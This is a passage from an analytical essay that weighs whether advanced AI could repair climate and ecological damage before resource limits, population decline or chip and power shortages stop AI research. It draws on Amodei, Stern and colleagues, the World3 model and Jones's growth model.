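War and political breakdown are the hardest cases for the optimists. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, because conflict has two sides and AI can help both. Better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to dictators. Disputes over who should pay for something are similarly hard to resolve. An excellent economic model could predict what a carbon tax would cost each household, but the households would still disagree about who ought to pay. AI might help them find a compromise, as Amodei hopes, but only if they prefer compromise to winning.

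This matters because Steel and colleagues define collapse partly as the loss of security and the rule of law, and a society with abundant clean energy could still lose both.

### What limits the speed of a cure

Amodei's best argument for rapid progress is that if talent limits major discoveries, millions of talented machines should produce many more. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that the same few people often make several of them. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system called CRISPR in the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years.

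But he lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time, and many have to happen in sequence. Data may not exist. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. Because of these limits, he expects biology to advance about 10 times faster rather than 100.

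Energy research faces most of the same limits. Google DeepMind's GNoME system identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number scientists had identified before, according to Stern and colleagues. A chemist still has to make each promising material, test whether it conducts or stores energy well, and check that it lasts. Then a company has to build a factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect research to accelerate most in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

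Suppose, for example, that a new type of power station would take 30 years to invent and perfect, and another 20 to build in large numbers. If AI made the research ten times faster, the whole process would take 23 years instead of 50. Even if the research took no time, construction would still take 20 years. Getting below that would require faster construction too. Robots that build factories and more robots might make that possible, but with ecological costs of their own.

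A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much, and doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time. For the climate, one way could be to put reflective particles high in the atmosphere, which could cool the planet without replacing power stations. This would avoid most of the construction but make the politics harder, as von Neumann expected of any attempt to control the climate. It would also do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic.

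How soon the repairs could start depends on when advanced AI arrives. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quotes Altman's estimate from "The Intelligence Age". Three thousand days from that essay's publication would be late 2032, and five thousand would be mid-2038. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei's view, from his 2026 essay, that AI could be building its own successors without human help in as little as one or two years. If superintelligence came in 2032 and needed five to ten years for its discoveries and another twenty for construction, the repairs would be complete between about 2057 and 2062. That is well within the century but too late to keep warming below the limits governments agreed in Paris.

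### What AI could save by 2035

Existing AI offers a more modest test of the claim that AI can supply what people lack. Stern and colleagues, at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq, estimated how much it could reduce emissions by 2035. They assumed that each clean technology's market share follows an S-curve. They rated each technology for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a scale from dark red to dark green, and used the history of similar products to convert the ratings into market shares. Then they judged how much AI would improve the ratings and read the new market shares off the curve. For electricity and cars, they added separate estimates of how AI would make equipment more productive.

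The table gives their results in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of greenhouse gases a year, with each gas converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecast supply and demand and manage the grid, so that solar and wind equipment delivers up to 20% more | 1.8 Gt |
| Meat and dairy | Find tastier and cheaper substitute proteins and encourage people to buy them | 0.9–3.0 Gt |
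| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourage shared trips, improve batteries and choose better sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 Gt |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 Gt |

These three sectors emitted about 27 Gt in 2023, so the savings would equal 12–20% of that. These savings would move the sectors an estimated 36% closer to an ambitious path of emission cuts. The estimate's baseline for 2035 without AI is fairly optimistic, because it comes from an IEA scenario based on the climate pledges governments have announced.

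The weakest part of the method is the judgement about how far AI would improve each rating. The S-curve converts that judgement into tonnes of carbon dioxide but doesn't test whether it is right. Meat and dairy are the clearest example, because they account for nearly all the difference between the low and high totals. In the most ambitious scenario, substitutes take 27–50% of the market by 2035, against 8–14% without AI. More than half of the 5.4 Gt therefore depends on a very large change in what people eat within about a decade. The electricity estimate also looks generous. Better management can recover power that would otherwise be wasted, but a solar panel's output depends mostly on sunlight.

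Stern and colleagues may overstate AI's benefits because they leave out the use of AI in activities that cause heavy emissions. They also leave out rebound effects, which occur when something becomes more efficient and people use more of it. But they may also understate the benefits, because they cover only three sectors, count only AI in its current form, and give no credit for better government policies. Their data are not public.

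Earlier estimates rested on weaker evidence. Brandt and Lesser (2023), in *AI could accelerate progress toward the world's climate goals. Here's how*, claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Brandt is Google's chief sustainability officer, and Lesser is the global chair of the consulting firm BCG. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, traced the figure through a chain of citations to a 2021 blog post, in which BCG had extrapolated it from its experience with clients.

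Joshi then collected 154 claims that AI helps the climate and recorded the evidence cited for each. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. The rest relied on sources such as corporate reports, news articles and unpublished academic work, according to Euronews (2026). Most of the claims came from an IEA report and from Google and Microsoft. About a third of the IEA's claims cited academic papers, a third cited corporate websites and a third cited no evidence. Most of Google's and Microsoft's claims cited none, according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*.

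This is good evidence that companies make these claims carelessly, but weaker evidence that the claims are false. A grid operator might save a great deal of fuel with AI and never publish a paper about it. The 154 claims also came from only eight sources, and environmental groups commissioned the study. One of them, the Green Web Foundation, describes 74% of the claims as unproven in *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), but that figure includes claims backed by a corporate report as well as claims backed by nothing. Joshi also seems to misread Stern and colleagues when he describes their 36% as a reduction in global emissions. Their highest estimate amounts to a cut of about a tenth in global emissions.

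### What AI uses and emits

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to IEA figures reported by Joshi, and their consumption had grown four times as fast as total consumption since 2017. The IEA expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030. It attributes only about 15% of their current demand to AI, with great uncertainty, but about half of the growth to the kind of servers that mostly run AI. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimates that AI systems caused between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025, which is at most 0.2% of the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year.

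AI's emissions are small now but rising quickly. Stern and colleagues expect all data centres together to add 0.4–1.6 Gt a year by 2035. They note that electricity use in their highest scenario exceeds that in both the IEA's main scenario and its faster "lift-off" scenario, so 1.6 Gt may be too high. Even at that level, half the lowest estimate of AI's emissions savings would offset those emissions. The IEA reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when its presenter argued that the savings would far outweigh the emissions even with rebound effects, but only if governments and companies created "the right conditions" for using AI widely in the energy sector.

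Joshi's strongest objection is that this comparison treats different kinds of AI as one. Most of the savings come from older kinds of machine learning that use little power, such as programs that forecast the wind. Most of the electricity goes to generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Joshi cites a Schneider Electric report in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. He found no case in which consumer chatbots had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. The benefits of wind forecasting don't justify the electricity chatbots use if people can have the forecasts without the chatbots.

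The objection works better against a company that uses its grid software to excuse its data centres than against Altman or Amodei, who expect the successors of today's chatbots to do scientific research in general. If they are right, spending on generative AI now would pay for the system that later finds a better battery. Joshi counts talk of a superintelligent solution among the industry's empty promises. He could be right, but chatbots' record on climate so far doesn't establish what a much more capable system would do.

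### Getting inventions into use

Amodei observes that people usually adopt a technology when each person can choose it alone, as with mobile phones. The technologies that stall tend to need a collective decision, and his main example is nuclear power. Climate technologies include both kinds. A family can buy an electric car on its own, but building a power line requires permission from every district it crosses, and neighbours can challenge it in court. Carbon removal is even harder to get adopted, because whoever pays to remove a tonne gets almost none of the benefit.

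Faster invention could make these delays matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology advanced at its usual rate but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a power line took ten years to approve, a century's worth of new technology could appear in that time, and the line might be obsolete before construction began. AI could write the applications and model the effects on wildlife within minutes, but it couldn't make the residents agree. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, puts more weight than Amodei does on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints.

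Most people who estimate large savings agree that governments would have to help. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) warns that market forces alone are unlikely to steer AI towards climate action, and Stern and colleagues call for an "active state" that pays for research and directs AI towards public goods. Brandt and Lesser want governments to share data, write efficiency into industrial rules and help supply data centres with carbon-free power. Schmidt would bet on AI because he thinks governments are too disorganized to meet their climate goals, but the published estimates of what AI could save assume that governments are organized enough to direct it.

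Many companies also have an interest in using AI for purposes other than repairing ecological damage. Joshi notes that oil and gas firms use it to find new deposits and extract more from old ones, and more advanced AI would presumably make them better at finding oil. Data centres compete with electric cars and heating for space on the grid, and some American utilities cite the new demand as a reason for keeping coal plants open.

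Most people making predictions in this dispute have interests of their own. Schmidt, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all have careers or money in AI. Amodei admits that an AI company praising AI can sound like propaganda, which is one reason he writes mostly about risks. The IEA report's reviewers included employees of Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. Nicholas Stern wrote an optimistic guest post for Google's website in 2024, also called *Green and intelligent*, before his group published its estimates. On the other side, Joshi worked for campaigners who oppose the expansion of data centres. These interests are a good reason to examine the assumptions behind the figures before looking at the totals, though they don't make anyone's figures wrong.

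### Marcus's objection to the bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Schmidt soon after the interview in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, which points to Schmidt's investments. Marcus argues that the benefits of AI were mostly promises, while its electricity use was real and would grow with every larger model. Like Joshi, he thinks Schmidt confused the specialized systems that might help the climate with the generative ones that use the power. He would rather move money to the specialized kind. He also objects to a few billionaires making such a bet on behalf of everyone else.

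Part of Marcus's argument is out of date. He doubted that generative AI could help with the climate when it couldn't reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, but the models of 2026 solve far harder problems. His complaint that no breakthroughs had materialized was too strong even at the time, since DeepMind's AlphaFold had already predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialized system, so it supports his advice about what to fund.

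The best reply to Marcus is that the emissions from building advanced AI are small compared with those it might prevent. Suppose data centres added 1.6 Gt every year for ten years. This is more than Stern and colleagues expect, since even their worst case reaches 1.6 Gt a year only by 2035. The total would be 16 Gt, which is about five months of world emissions and would warm the planet by less than 0.01°C. The world emits about 40 Gt a year, so a 10% chance of ending all emissions four years sooner would also save an expected 16 Gt (0.1 × 4 × 40), and even someone very sceptical about AI could accept that bet.

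But this reply doesn't address Marcus's point about who decides or the chance that advanced AI would itself be dangerous, and it covers only the emissions from data centres. It also holds only if nobody relaxes other efforts to cut emissions because they expect a rescue. Schmidt's remark could easily have that effect, since he treats the climate goals as already lost. Even if the world misses those goals, more warming will do more damage, so 2.5°C of warming would be worse than 2°C.

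### What ten years of waiting would cost

If people made no further effort to cut emissions for ten years because they expected AI to solve the problem, they would emit about 400 Gt of carbon dioxide, at about 40 Gt a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 Gt warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The ten years of emissions would therefore add about 0.18°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.11°C to 0.25°C.

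Removing the 400 Gt afterwards at $100 a tonne would cost $40 trillion. Stern and colleagues estimate that the world needs to invest $4 trillion or more a year in the climate by 2030, so removal would cost about ten years of that investment. The $100 price is optimistic, since machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air currently cost several times as much to run. AI could make them cheaper, but even a superintelligence could not use less energy than the thermodynamic minimum, which at today's concentration is about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne of carbon dioxide separated from the air. For 400 Gt, that comes to roughly 49,000 terawatt-hours, more than a year and a half of the world's electricity.

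Whether the wait would be worthwhile depends on what people would have done instead. The table compares five simple emissions paths, each starting at 40 Gt a year. Once emissions begin to fall, they fall in a straight line, except where AI changes the pace or ends them overnight.

| Path | Total emitted | Added warming |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now and reach zero in 20 years | 400 Gt | 0.18°C |
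| Wait 10 years, then AI ends all emissions overnight | 400 Gt | 0.18°C |
| Start now but reach zero in 40 years | 800 Gt | 0.36°C |
| Wait 10 years, then reach zero in 20 years with AI's help | 800 Gt | 0.36°C |
| Start now on the 40-year path, then AI doubles the pace after 10 years | 575 Gt | 0.26°C |

If people could reach zero emissions in 20 years without advanced AI, waiting ten years for it would at best lead to the same total emissions, and only if AI then ended emissions overnight. Schmidt would presumably answer that nobody is going to reach zero in 20 years, and he is probably right. If the alternative is a slow 40-year path, waiting for AI and then cutting quickly leads to the same total. But starting slowly now and speeding up when AI arrives would emit 225 Gt less than either, an amount that would cost $22.5 trillion to remove. People who expect AI to help therefore have no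 reason to wait for it, unless cutting emissions now would seriously slow its development. Requiring data centres to run on clean power would make AI somewhat more expensive, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building it.

These figures also treat a tonne removed later as equal to a tonne never emitted, which is true only of its effect on the atmosphere. Carbon removal could lower the temperature again, but it couldn't restore species that had died out in the meantime. New coral could grow on a dead reef once the water cooled, though perhaps not the same kinds. Glaciers take centuries to regrow, and the deep ocean would hold its extra heat for a long time, so the sea would stay higher for generations after the air had cooled. A family that had left a flooded island might eventually be able to return, but by then their grandchildren could be living elsewhere and speaking a different language.

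## The case that ecological or social breakdown comes first

People who hope AI will repair the climate assume that AI development can continue until AI is good enough to do so. Some writers expect environmental damage, scarce resources or a falling population to stop development first. They will be right only if a breakdown is severe enough to stop AI research and comes before that research succeeds.

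### Damage to the biosphere

In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2017) argues that writers such as Kurzweil greatly underestimate the danger from climate change and species loss, and how much technology depends on a healthy biosphere. Kurzweil points out that computing power kept rising through wars and depressions, but these all happened in a fairly stable climate, so his curves can't show what would happen to computing in an unstable one.

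Peacock wants work on computers to continue, but he objects to relying on hypothetical advances in AI to solve ecological problems. He would rather encourage human ingenuity, which has rescued the species before. His position has some tension, since human ingenuity depends on the biosphere at least as much as computers do, and AI is a product of that ingenuity.

In *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018), Piero Scaruffi says he thinks humanity may go extinct before it produces "a single decent artificial intelligence", because the science behind climate forecasts has an excellent record, while AI's main achievement was winning board games. The comparison is out of date, since AI systems now do far more than play games. It was also unfair in 2018, because climate science's record supports its forecasts of warming, and very few climate scientists forecast extinction.

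Scaruffi's argument about resources is better. People used the cheapest resources first, so each new litre of oil tends to take more work to extract than the last. Like Dator, he thinks the combination of crises matters more than any one of them, and he suggests that an "ecological singularity" may come before the technological one. AI adds to the strain because computers and robots need energy and scarce metals. The race to build intelligent machines might therefore make disasters more likely before the machines can help prevent them.

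The physicist Tom Murphy makes a similar case on his blog, Do the Math. He defines collapse as a drastic and probably chaotic fall in the energy and resources each person uses, after which people might not be able to maintain much of today's technology. That would almost certainly end AI research. Murphy compares modern growth to spending an inheritance, and he thinks people will put off replacing fossil fuels until the supply is already falling. Building wind and solar power takes a lot of energy, so they would then be in what he calls an energy trap.

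Suppose, with invented figures, that a country uses 100 units of energy a year and its fossil fuel supply starts to fall by 2 units a year. It could build enough new equipment each year to replace the loss. If the equipment took three years to generate as much energy as was used to make it, building it would take 6 units a year, leaving 92 for everything else. If the country built nothing, it would still have 98 units in the first year and wouldn't drop below 92 until the fifth. A government facing an election within four years would have an obvious reason to build nothing.

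The trap is milder for modern solar panels, which typically generate as much energy in about a year as it took to make them. Building them would then take 2 units of energy, and building nothing would look better only in the first year. Storage and power lines would take additional energy to build. In 2021, Murphy also wrote that wind and solar power would take more than a century to replace current energy use at their recent rate of expansion, but the number of solar panels installed each year has since roughly quadrupled.

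The greater weakness of Murphy's case, for the question of which comes first, is that he doesn't say when collapse would happen. He would count a collapse at any time in the next 1,000 years as a failure. One of his calculations shows that if energy use keeps growing by 2% a year, waste heat alone would bring the Earth to boiling point in 400 years. Even if these limits are real, AI researchers could still have enough time to build advanced AI first. Scaruffi thinks catastrophe will come sooner than the pessimists predict, but he gives no date either.

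### How World3 produces a collapse

The best-known attempt to work out when growth might stop is World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth*. It simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 using stocks, which are quantities that build up and run down, such as people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. Stocks change through flows, such as births and deaths for population, or investment and wear for industrial capital.

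Two feedback loops make the model's economy grow exponentially. More people have more children, who start families of their own 15 to 30 years later. More factories make more goods, including the machines for further factories. Limited land and resources constrain both loops. *A Synopsis*, a summary of the book's thirty-year update by three of its original authors, Meadows, Randers and Meadows, explains that as resources become harder to obtain, extracting them takes capital that would otherwise have been reinvested in industry.

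A made-up example shows how this can reverse growth. A country has 100 factories, and 7 wear out each year. Every 100 factories that aren't supplying the mines can build 12 new ones a year. While the mines need the output of only 5 factories, the other 95 build 11.4 new ones a year, and the total grows by 4.4. Once the mines need the output of 42, the other 58 build just under 7, and the country starts to lose factories even though it still has plenty of ore underground. In World3, the shrinking industry also supplies less to farms and health services, so the death rate rises.

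Delays make the fall worse. In the standard version, pollution takes 20 years to do its full harm. By the time crops suffer, factories have released another 20 years' worth, so closing them all then wouldn't stop the damage.

The modellers ran World3 many times with different assumptions. The table describes four of the runs and shows how often each came closest to real data in Gaya Herrington's 2021 paper, *Update to limits to growth*.

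| Run | Assumptions | What happens | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Twentieth-century habits continue | Costly resources cause a collapse | 4 |
| Doubled resources | As above, with twice the resources | Pollution causes a later collapse | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Output declines, but without a collapse | 7 |
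| Stabilized world | The same technology, small families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

In the comprehensive technology run, technology improves by 4% a year. Farms produce more per hectare, industry uses fewer resources, and by 2040 pollution is 48% below its 2000 level. At the end of the century, just under eight billion people live about as well as people did in 2000. Industrial output still starts to fall around 2040, because protecting people from hunger, pollution and soil erosion takes more and more of the capital. But the population holds steady, unlike in the collapse runs, where food becomes scarce and the death rate rises.

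This run comes closest to what AI optimists expect, but its technological progress is too slow to test their view. At 4% a year, technology becomes a little more than twice as good in 20 years. A century of progress at that rate would make it about 50 times as good, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress within a decade. Meadows and colleagues have a reply that doesn't depend on the rate. They argue that technology serves the goals of the society that develops it, so a society that wants short-term gain will invent better ways to exploit nature. Oil companies' use of AI to find new deposits is a fair example.

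### What the data can tell so far

Herrington compared the four runs with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. For each variable, she measured the model's error in the latest value, its error in the recent rate of change, and its average error over several decades. A run could count as the closest fit only if its errors were within set limits, for example 20% for the value and 50% for the rate of change. For two variables, no run met the limits. When runs fitted equally well, she counted each as the closest fit, so the numbers in the table add up to more than ten.

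The comprehensive technology run fit the data best seven times, only one more than the doubled resources run. The two runs hardly differ before 2020, and Herrington's data ended between 2015 and 2020. On human welfare, the technology run fit better because its rate of change was off by 40%, within the 50% limit, while the doubled resources run's was off by 62%. Their welfare values were only about one percentage point apart. Herrington warns that a few more years of data could change which run fits best.

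Her comparison also couldn't use resources to tell the first two runs apart, even though resources are what distinguish them. Nobody knows the world's total stock, so she compared the fraction remaining, which doesn't show how large the stock was to begin with. Both runs start at 100% in 1900, and she notes that they then follow the same curve.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, tried to improve the model instead of choosing between existing runs. Their program varied 35 of its parameters one at a time, kept whichever value most reduced the total error against eight sets of data, and repeated the process many times. The new version had an 18% smaller error than the business-as-usual run. In this version, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

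Although the new version has a smaller total error, it fits food, resources and human welfare worse than business as usual does. It fits industrial output and pollution much better. Some of the new values are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution does its harm rises from 20 years to more than 100, which pushes the pollution peak about 50 years later and helps to explain why resources cause the collapse. The share of working-age people in the labour force becomes 1.02, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1, but a program that only minimizes error doesn't check for this. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak and say that the model's equations hold only while the curves are rising.

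So far the predicted slump hasn't appeared. Berndt Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, entered the published values into the same program and found that industrial output should have dropped sharply by 2025. IMF figures show world industrial output still growing in the first quarter of 2026, thanks mostly to emerging economies. A survey of purchasing managers reported by S&P Global (2026) found that factory output then had its best quarter in five years and was still growing quickly in July. This growth rules out a collapse that had already begun in 2025, though output could still peak by 2030.

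Warm, who is sympathetic to World3, thinks the pandemic distorted the data. He raised the initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, which moved the peak later and made the model match world motor vehicle production. He admits he can't tell how well the model's resource units match real tonnes of fuel. The original run, in which resources run out first, used 1 trillion units and the doubled resources run uses 2 trillion, so each correction has moved the model further from the original. If modellers can raise this number whenever the peak fails to arrive, its absence can't count as evidence against the model.

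### Objections to the model

*The Limits to Growth* presented its runs as illustrations of how the world might behave. Its authors have always denied that the runs were forecasts, but many readers took them that way. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) partly blames the book for presenting an exploratory model as something more scientific. It also notes that the results were so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune those parameters to get the published runs. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues say that World3 has thousands of parameters, and they think it is nearly impossible to find realistic values for all of them.

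Supporters answer that most model runs end in collapse whatever numbers are used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the runs use much the same equations, in which growth is exponential, the limits are expensive to raise, and the warnings come late. Changing the numbers shows what follows from these assumptions but doesn't test them.

Economists object mainly to the book's treatment of prices. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that a scarce resource becomes expensive, which encourages people to find or invent substitutes. Fuel has mostly followed this pattern. Jorgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, concluded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than its business-as-usual scenario assumed, and he expected pollution to stop growth instead. But prices do little to limit pollution, because a company that releases carbon dioxide usually pays for little of the damage. Solow expected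 taxes and rules to fix that, and Herrington replies that governments still subsidize fossil fuels heavily. Prices also mostly fail to protect the biosphere Peacock describes, because nobody buys or sells a stable climate.

World3 leaves out wars, corruption and earthquakes, so Meadows and colleagues think it is too optimistic. Warm points out that it also leaves out renewable energy, which makes it too pessimistic. For questions about AI, its worst omission is the differences between countries, because it treats the whole world as one place. Most advanced AI research happens in a few rich countries, and a falling world average doesn't show whether those countries are declining too.

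Badoual and colleagues study a much simpler model, with only four equations. Its population grows when people have large reserves per head and shrinks when they don't. A lasting population is possible only if the rate at which each person can extract resources from nature, h, satisfies

B < h < B + C,

where B is what each person consumes when the population is steady and C measures how well nature can regrow. If h is below B, people can't gather enough to live on. If it is above B + C, they strip nature faster than it recovers. Non-renewable resources don't appear in the condition at all, because any lasting population eventually uses them up. This agrees with Murphy's comparison to an inheritance.

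The simple model gives some support to people who expect a late rescue by AI. Late action often prevented extinction if nature could recover, even if recovery was delayed, but the population always collapsed when the damage to nature was permanent. Although the model is far too simple to predict dates, it suggests that a rescue depends more on which kinds of damage are reversible than on how capable the AI is.

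### Too few people to have new ideas

Scaruffi remarks that a declining population may be as dangerous as a growing one. The economist Charles Jones gives one reason in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, people make discoveries, so knowledge grows faster when there are more people. Economists had usually assumed that the population would grow or hold steady. Jones asked what would happen if it shrank, as it would if families everywhere kept having fewer than about two children.

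In the simplest version, the growth rate of knowledge, g, is proportional to the population. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, then g shrinks at the same rate, and all the growth still to come adds up to g/η. Suppose knowledge grows by 2% a year today and the population shrinks by 1% a year. Then g/η is 2, and living standards level off at e², or about 7.4 times today's level. If ideas also get harder to find, the final level is

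(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

times today's, where β measures how quickly they get harder. With β at 3, which is in line with some estimates for the American economy, living standards never even double. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Knowledge stops growing while the number of people falls towards zero.

Population decline would be a very slow way to stop AI. A population shrinking by 1% a year takes 69 years to halve, and the world's is still growing. In 2024 the United Nations expected it to peak in the 2080s, although birth rates in several countries have since been lower than expected. Jones doesn't present the model as a forecast, and he mentions that AI could sustain the supply of new ideas when there are fewer people.

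Under the two-clock model, someone who expects AGI soon can ignore the demographic argument, but a sceptic who thinks it is a century away should take it seriously. Suppose the population started shrinking by 1% a year now, and the yearly chance of creating advanced AI shrank at the same rate. Ignoring every other danger, the chance that AI would ever arrive would be 1 − e^(−a/η), where a is its yearly chance today and η is the rate of decline, 0.01. If the median wait without the decline were 10 years, AI would be almost certain to arrive. If it were 24 years, the chance would be about 94%, and if it were 100 years, only 50%.

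The economist Robin Hanson is closer to the second group. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has argued since 2023 that innovation depends on the size of the economy and would nearly stop once a falling population made the economy shrink. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, the pause could last for generations. He thinks the people most likely to end it are the descendants of small, devout groups with large families, such as the Amish and the most traditional Orthodox Jews. The Amish would have to become much more interested in computers to develop AGI, and they would also need time to grow. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would take about 225 years to reach a billion.

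Hanson's scenario depends on these groups keeping their birth rates and customs for centuries, which few groups have done. Jones's result also leaves room to recruit more researchers, because only about one person in a thousand works as one. Doubling that share would make up for 69 years of population decline at 1% a year. A country would still have enough people to train, though one with many pensioners might find it hard to pay for the extra scientists.

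### How a crisis could reach AI

A crisis could stop AI research much sooner by interrupting the supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips require. A local collapse in one of these places could harm AI more than the failure of several much larger countries.

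Chipmakers have coped well with small shocks. Ukraine supplied roughly half of the purified neon used in making chips before Russia invaded in 2022, and manufacturers got by on stockpiles and other suppliers. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that produces most of the very pure quartz used in making silicon for chips. The mines restarted within weeks, before the interruption did much damage. Neither case shows what would happen if several suppliers failed at once, or if roads and ports stayed closed.

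The shortages of 2026 have mostly come from AI's own growth. The South Korean company SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought all the memory it would make in 2026. In December its American rival Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers in order to supply data centres. The research firm TrendForce expected the contract price of ordinary memory to rise by more than half in the first three months of 2026. Makers of phones and laptops suffered most, since AI companies could pay more.

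AI demand also protected chipmakers from a real crisis. Trade and Industry Development's *Global Manufacturing Industry Growth Downgraded to 2.6% Amid Geopolitical Disruptions* reports that forecasters cut their outlook for world manufacturing in 2026 because of international conflict. They still expected chip production to grow by 10.7% in the United States and 10.3% in South Korea.

Electricity is harder to get quickly. In parts of Virginia, the state with the most data centres, the local utility has warned that large new ones could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 American states, held an auction in December 2025 to secure power for the year starting in June 2027. The auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its target, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. Some AI companies have responded by installing their own gas turbines, but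 these have long waiting lists too.

AI companies could run out of money before they run out of chips or power. They spend heavily on data centres years before they know whether it will pay off, so a crash that frightened investors could halt construction within months. The internet crash of 2000 halted construction by telephone and cable companies in this way. The cables they had laid still worked, and other firms bought them cheaply.

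War could stop trade for longer. Do the Math predicts wars over oil and minerals, and a war over Taiwan, whatever its cause, would stop most deliveries of advanced chips. Research could continue for a while on existing computers, which companies typically expect to last five or six years. Building replacement chip factories elsewhere would take at least several years, and they would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

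These cases suggest that a shortage becomes a collapse when even a rich buyer can no longer get chips by paying more or waiting longer. Money would not help at that point because the people who knew how to make some essential part would have scattered or died, and nobody could train others quickly enough.

The difference matters in the two-clock model. If a shortage stopped all progress for five years and then ended, the chance of AI coming first would drop from 87% in the earlier example to 83%. If the same crisis also left the world more fragile, raising the yearly chance of collapse to 3% from the start, the chance of AI coming first would drop to 60%.

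### How AI research might survive

Even if energy became scarce, an intelligence explosion might not need much of it. Anders Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* argues that nobody knows how much it would take. The amount could be modest if superintelligence depends on a few clever insights, or very large if it depends on processing huge amounts of data. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most laptops use under load, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently require much energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, but Sandberg calculated that, on past trends in efficiency, computers wouldn't reach that limit until about 2048.

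Sandberg found that computers were becoming more efficient about as fast as people were adding computing power, so their total energy use was hardly changing. Since then, AI has advanced mostly by using more computing power, and data centres' electricity use has grown rapidly. Researchers may still find ways to build advanced AI with much less computing power, but finding them might require experiments that only large data centres can run. A society without enough energy to run those data centres would then be unable to do the experiments.

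Substitution should protect AI from many shortages of materials. A chip contains very little of most metals, so its maker can pay a high price for them or redesign the chip to use something else. Scaruffi concedes that fracking made a limited supply of gas last longer, but he worries that such successes remove the motive to prepare for when it runs out. Substitutes also take time to develop and test before factories can use them.

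Governments could also protect AI from a crisis that ruined other industries. Data centres still use so little of the world's electricity that a rich state could keep its own running while it rationed power to households. It would have a strong reason to do so if it thought AI would win a war or end the crisis. Scaruffi observes that war often speeds up technology, and credits the Second World War with advances in radar, nuclear physics and electronics. This counts against his argument, since the breakdown he fears could make advanced AI arrive sooner.

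The United States made those advances with its factories intact and its people well fed. A government that couldn't feed its cities would find it much harder to guard a data centre or justify supplying it with power. Even a secure state would need partners, because no country makes every part of an advanced chip. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed far fewer kinds of imports than chipmaking does, but it still got most of its uranium ore from the Belgian Congo.

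## The case that one accelerating process drives both

Some writers think one process drives both advanced AI and ecological collapse. Those who expect AI to rescue civilization and those who expect breakdown to stop AI instead treat the two events as a race. On the single-process view, more people and more wealth produce more inventions, and the inventions support still more people and wealth. This growth uses more energy and does more damage to the biosphere. AI is the latest of the inventions, and ecological breakdown is the latest harm from the growth. Several writers who hold this view have fitted equations to the growth, and some of the equations reach infinity at a definite date this century.

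### How growth can reach infinity at a definite date

Exponential growth never gets there. A population that doubles every 50 years becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. Its growth is proportional to its size,

dN/dt = kN,

where N is the population, t is time and k is a constant. The feedback loops in World3 work in roughly this way.

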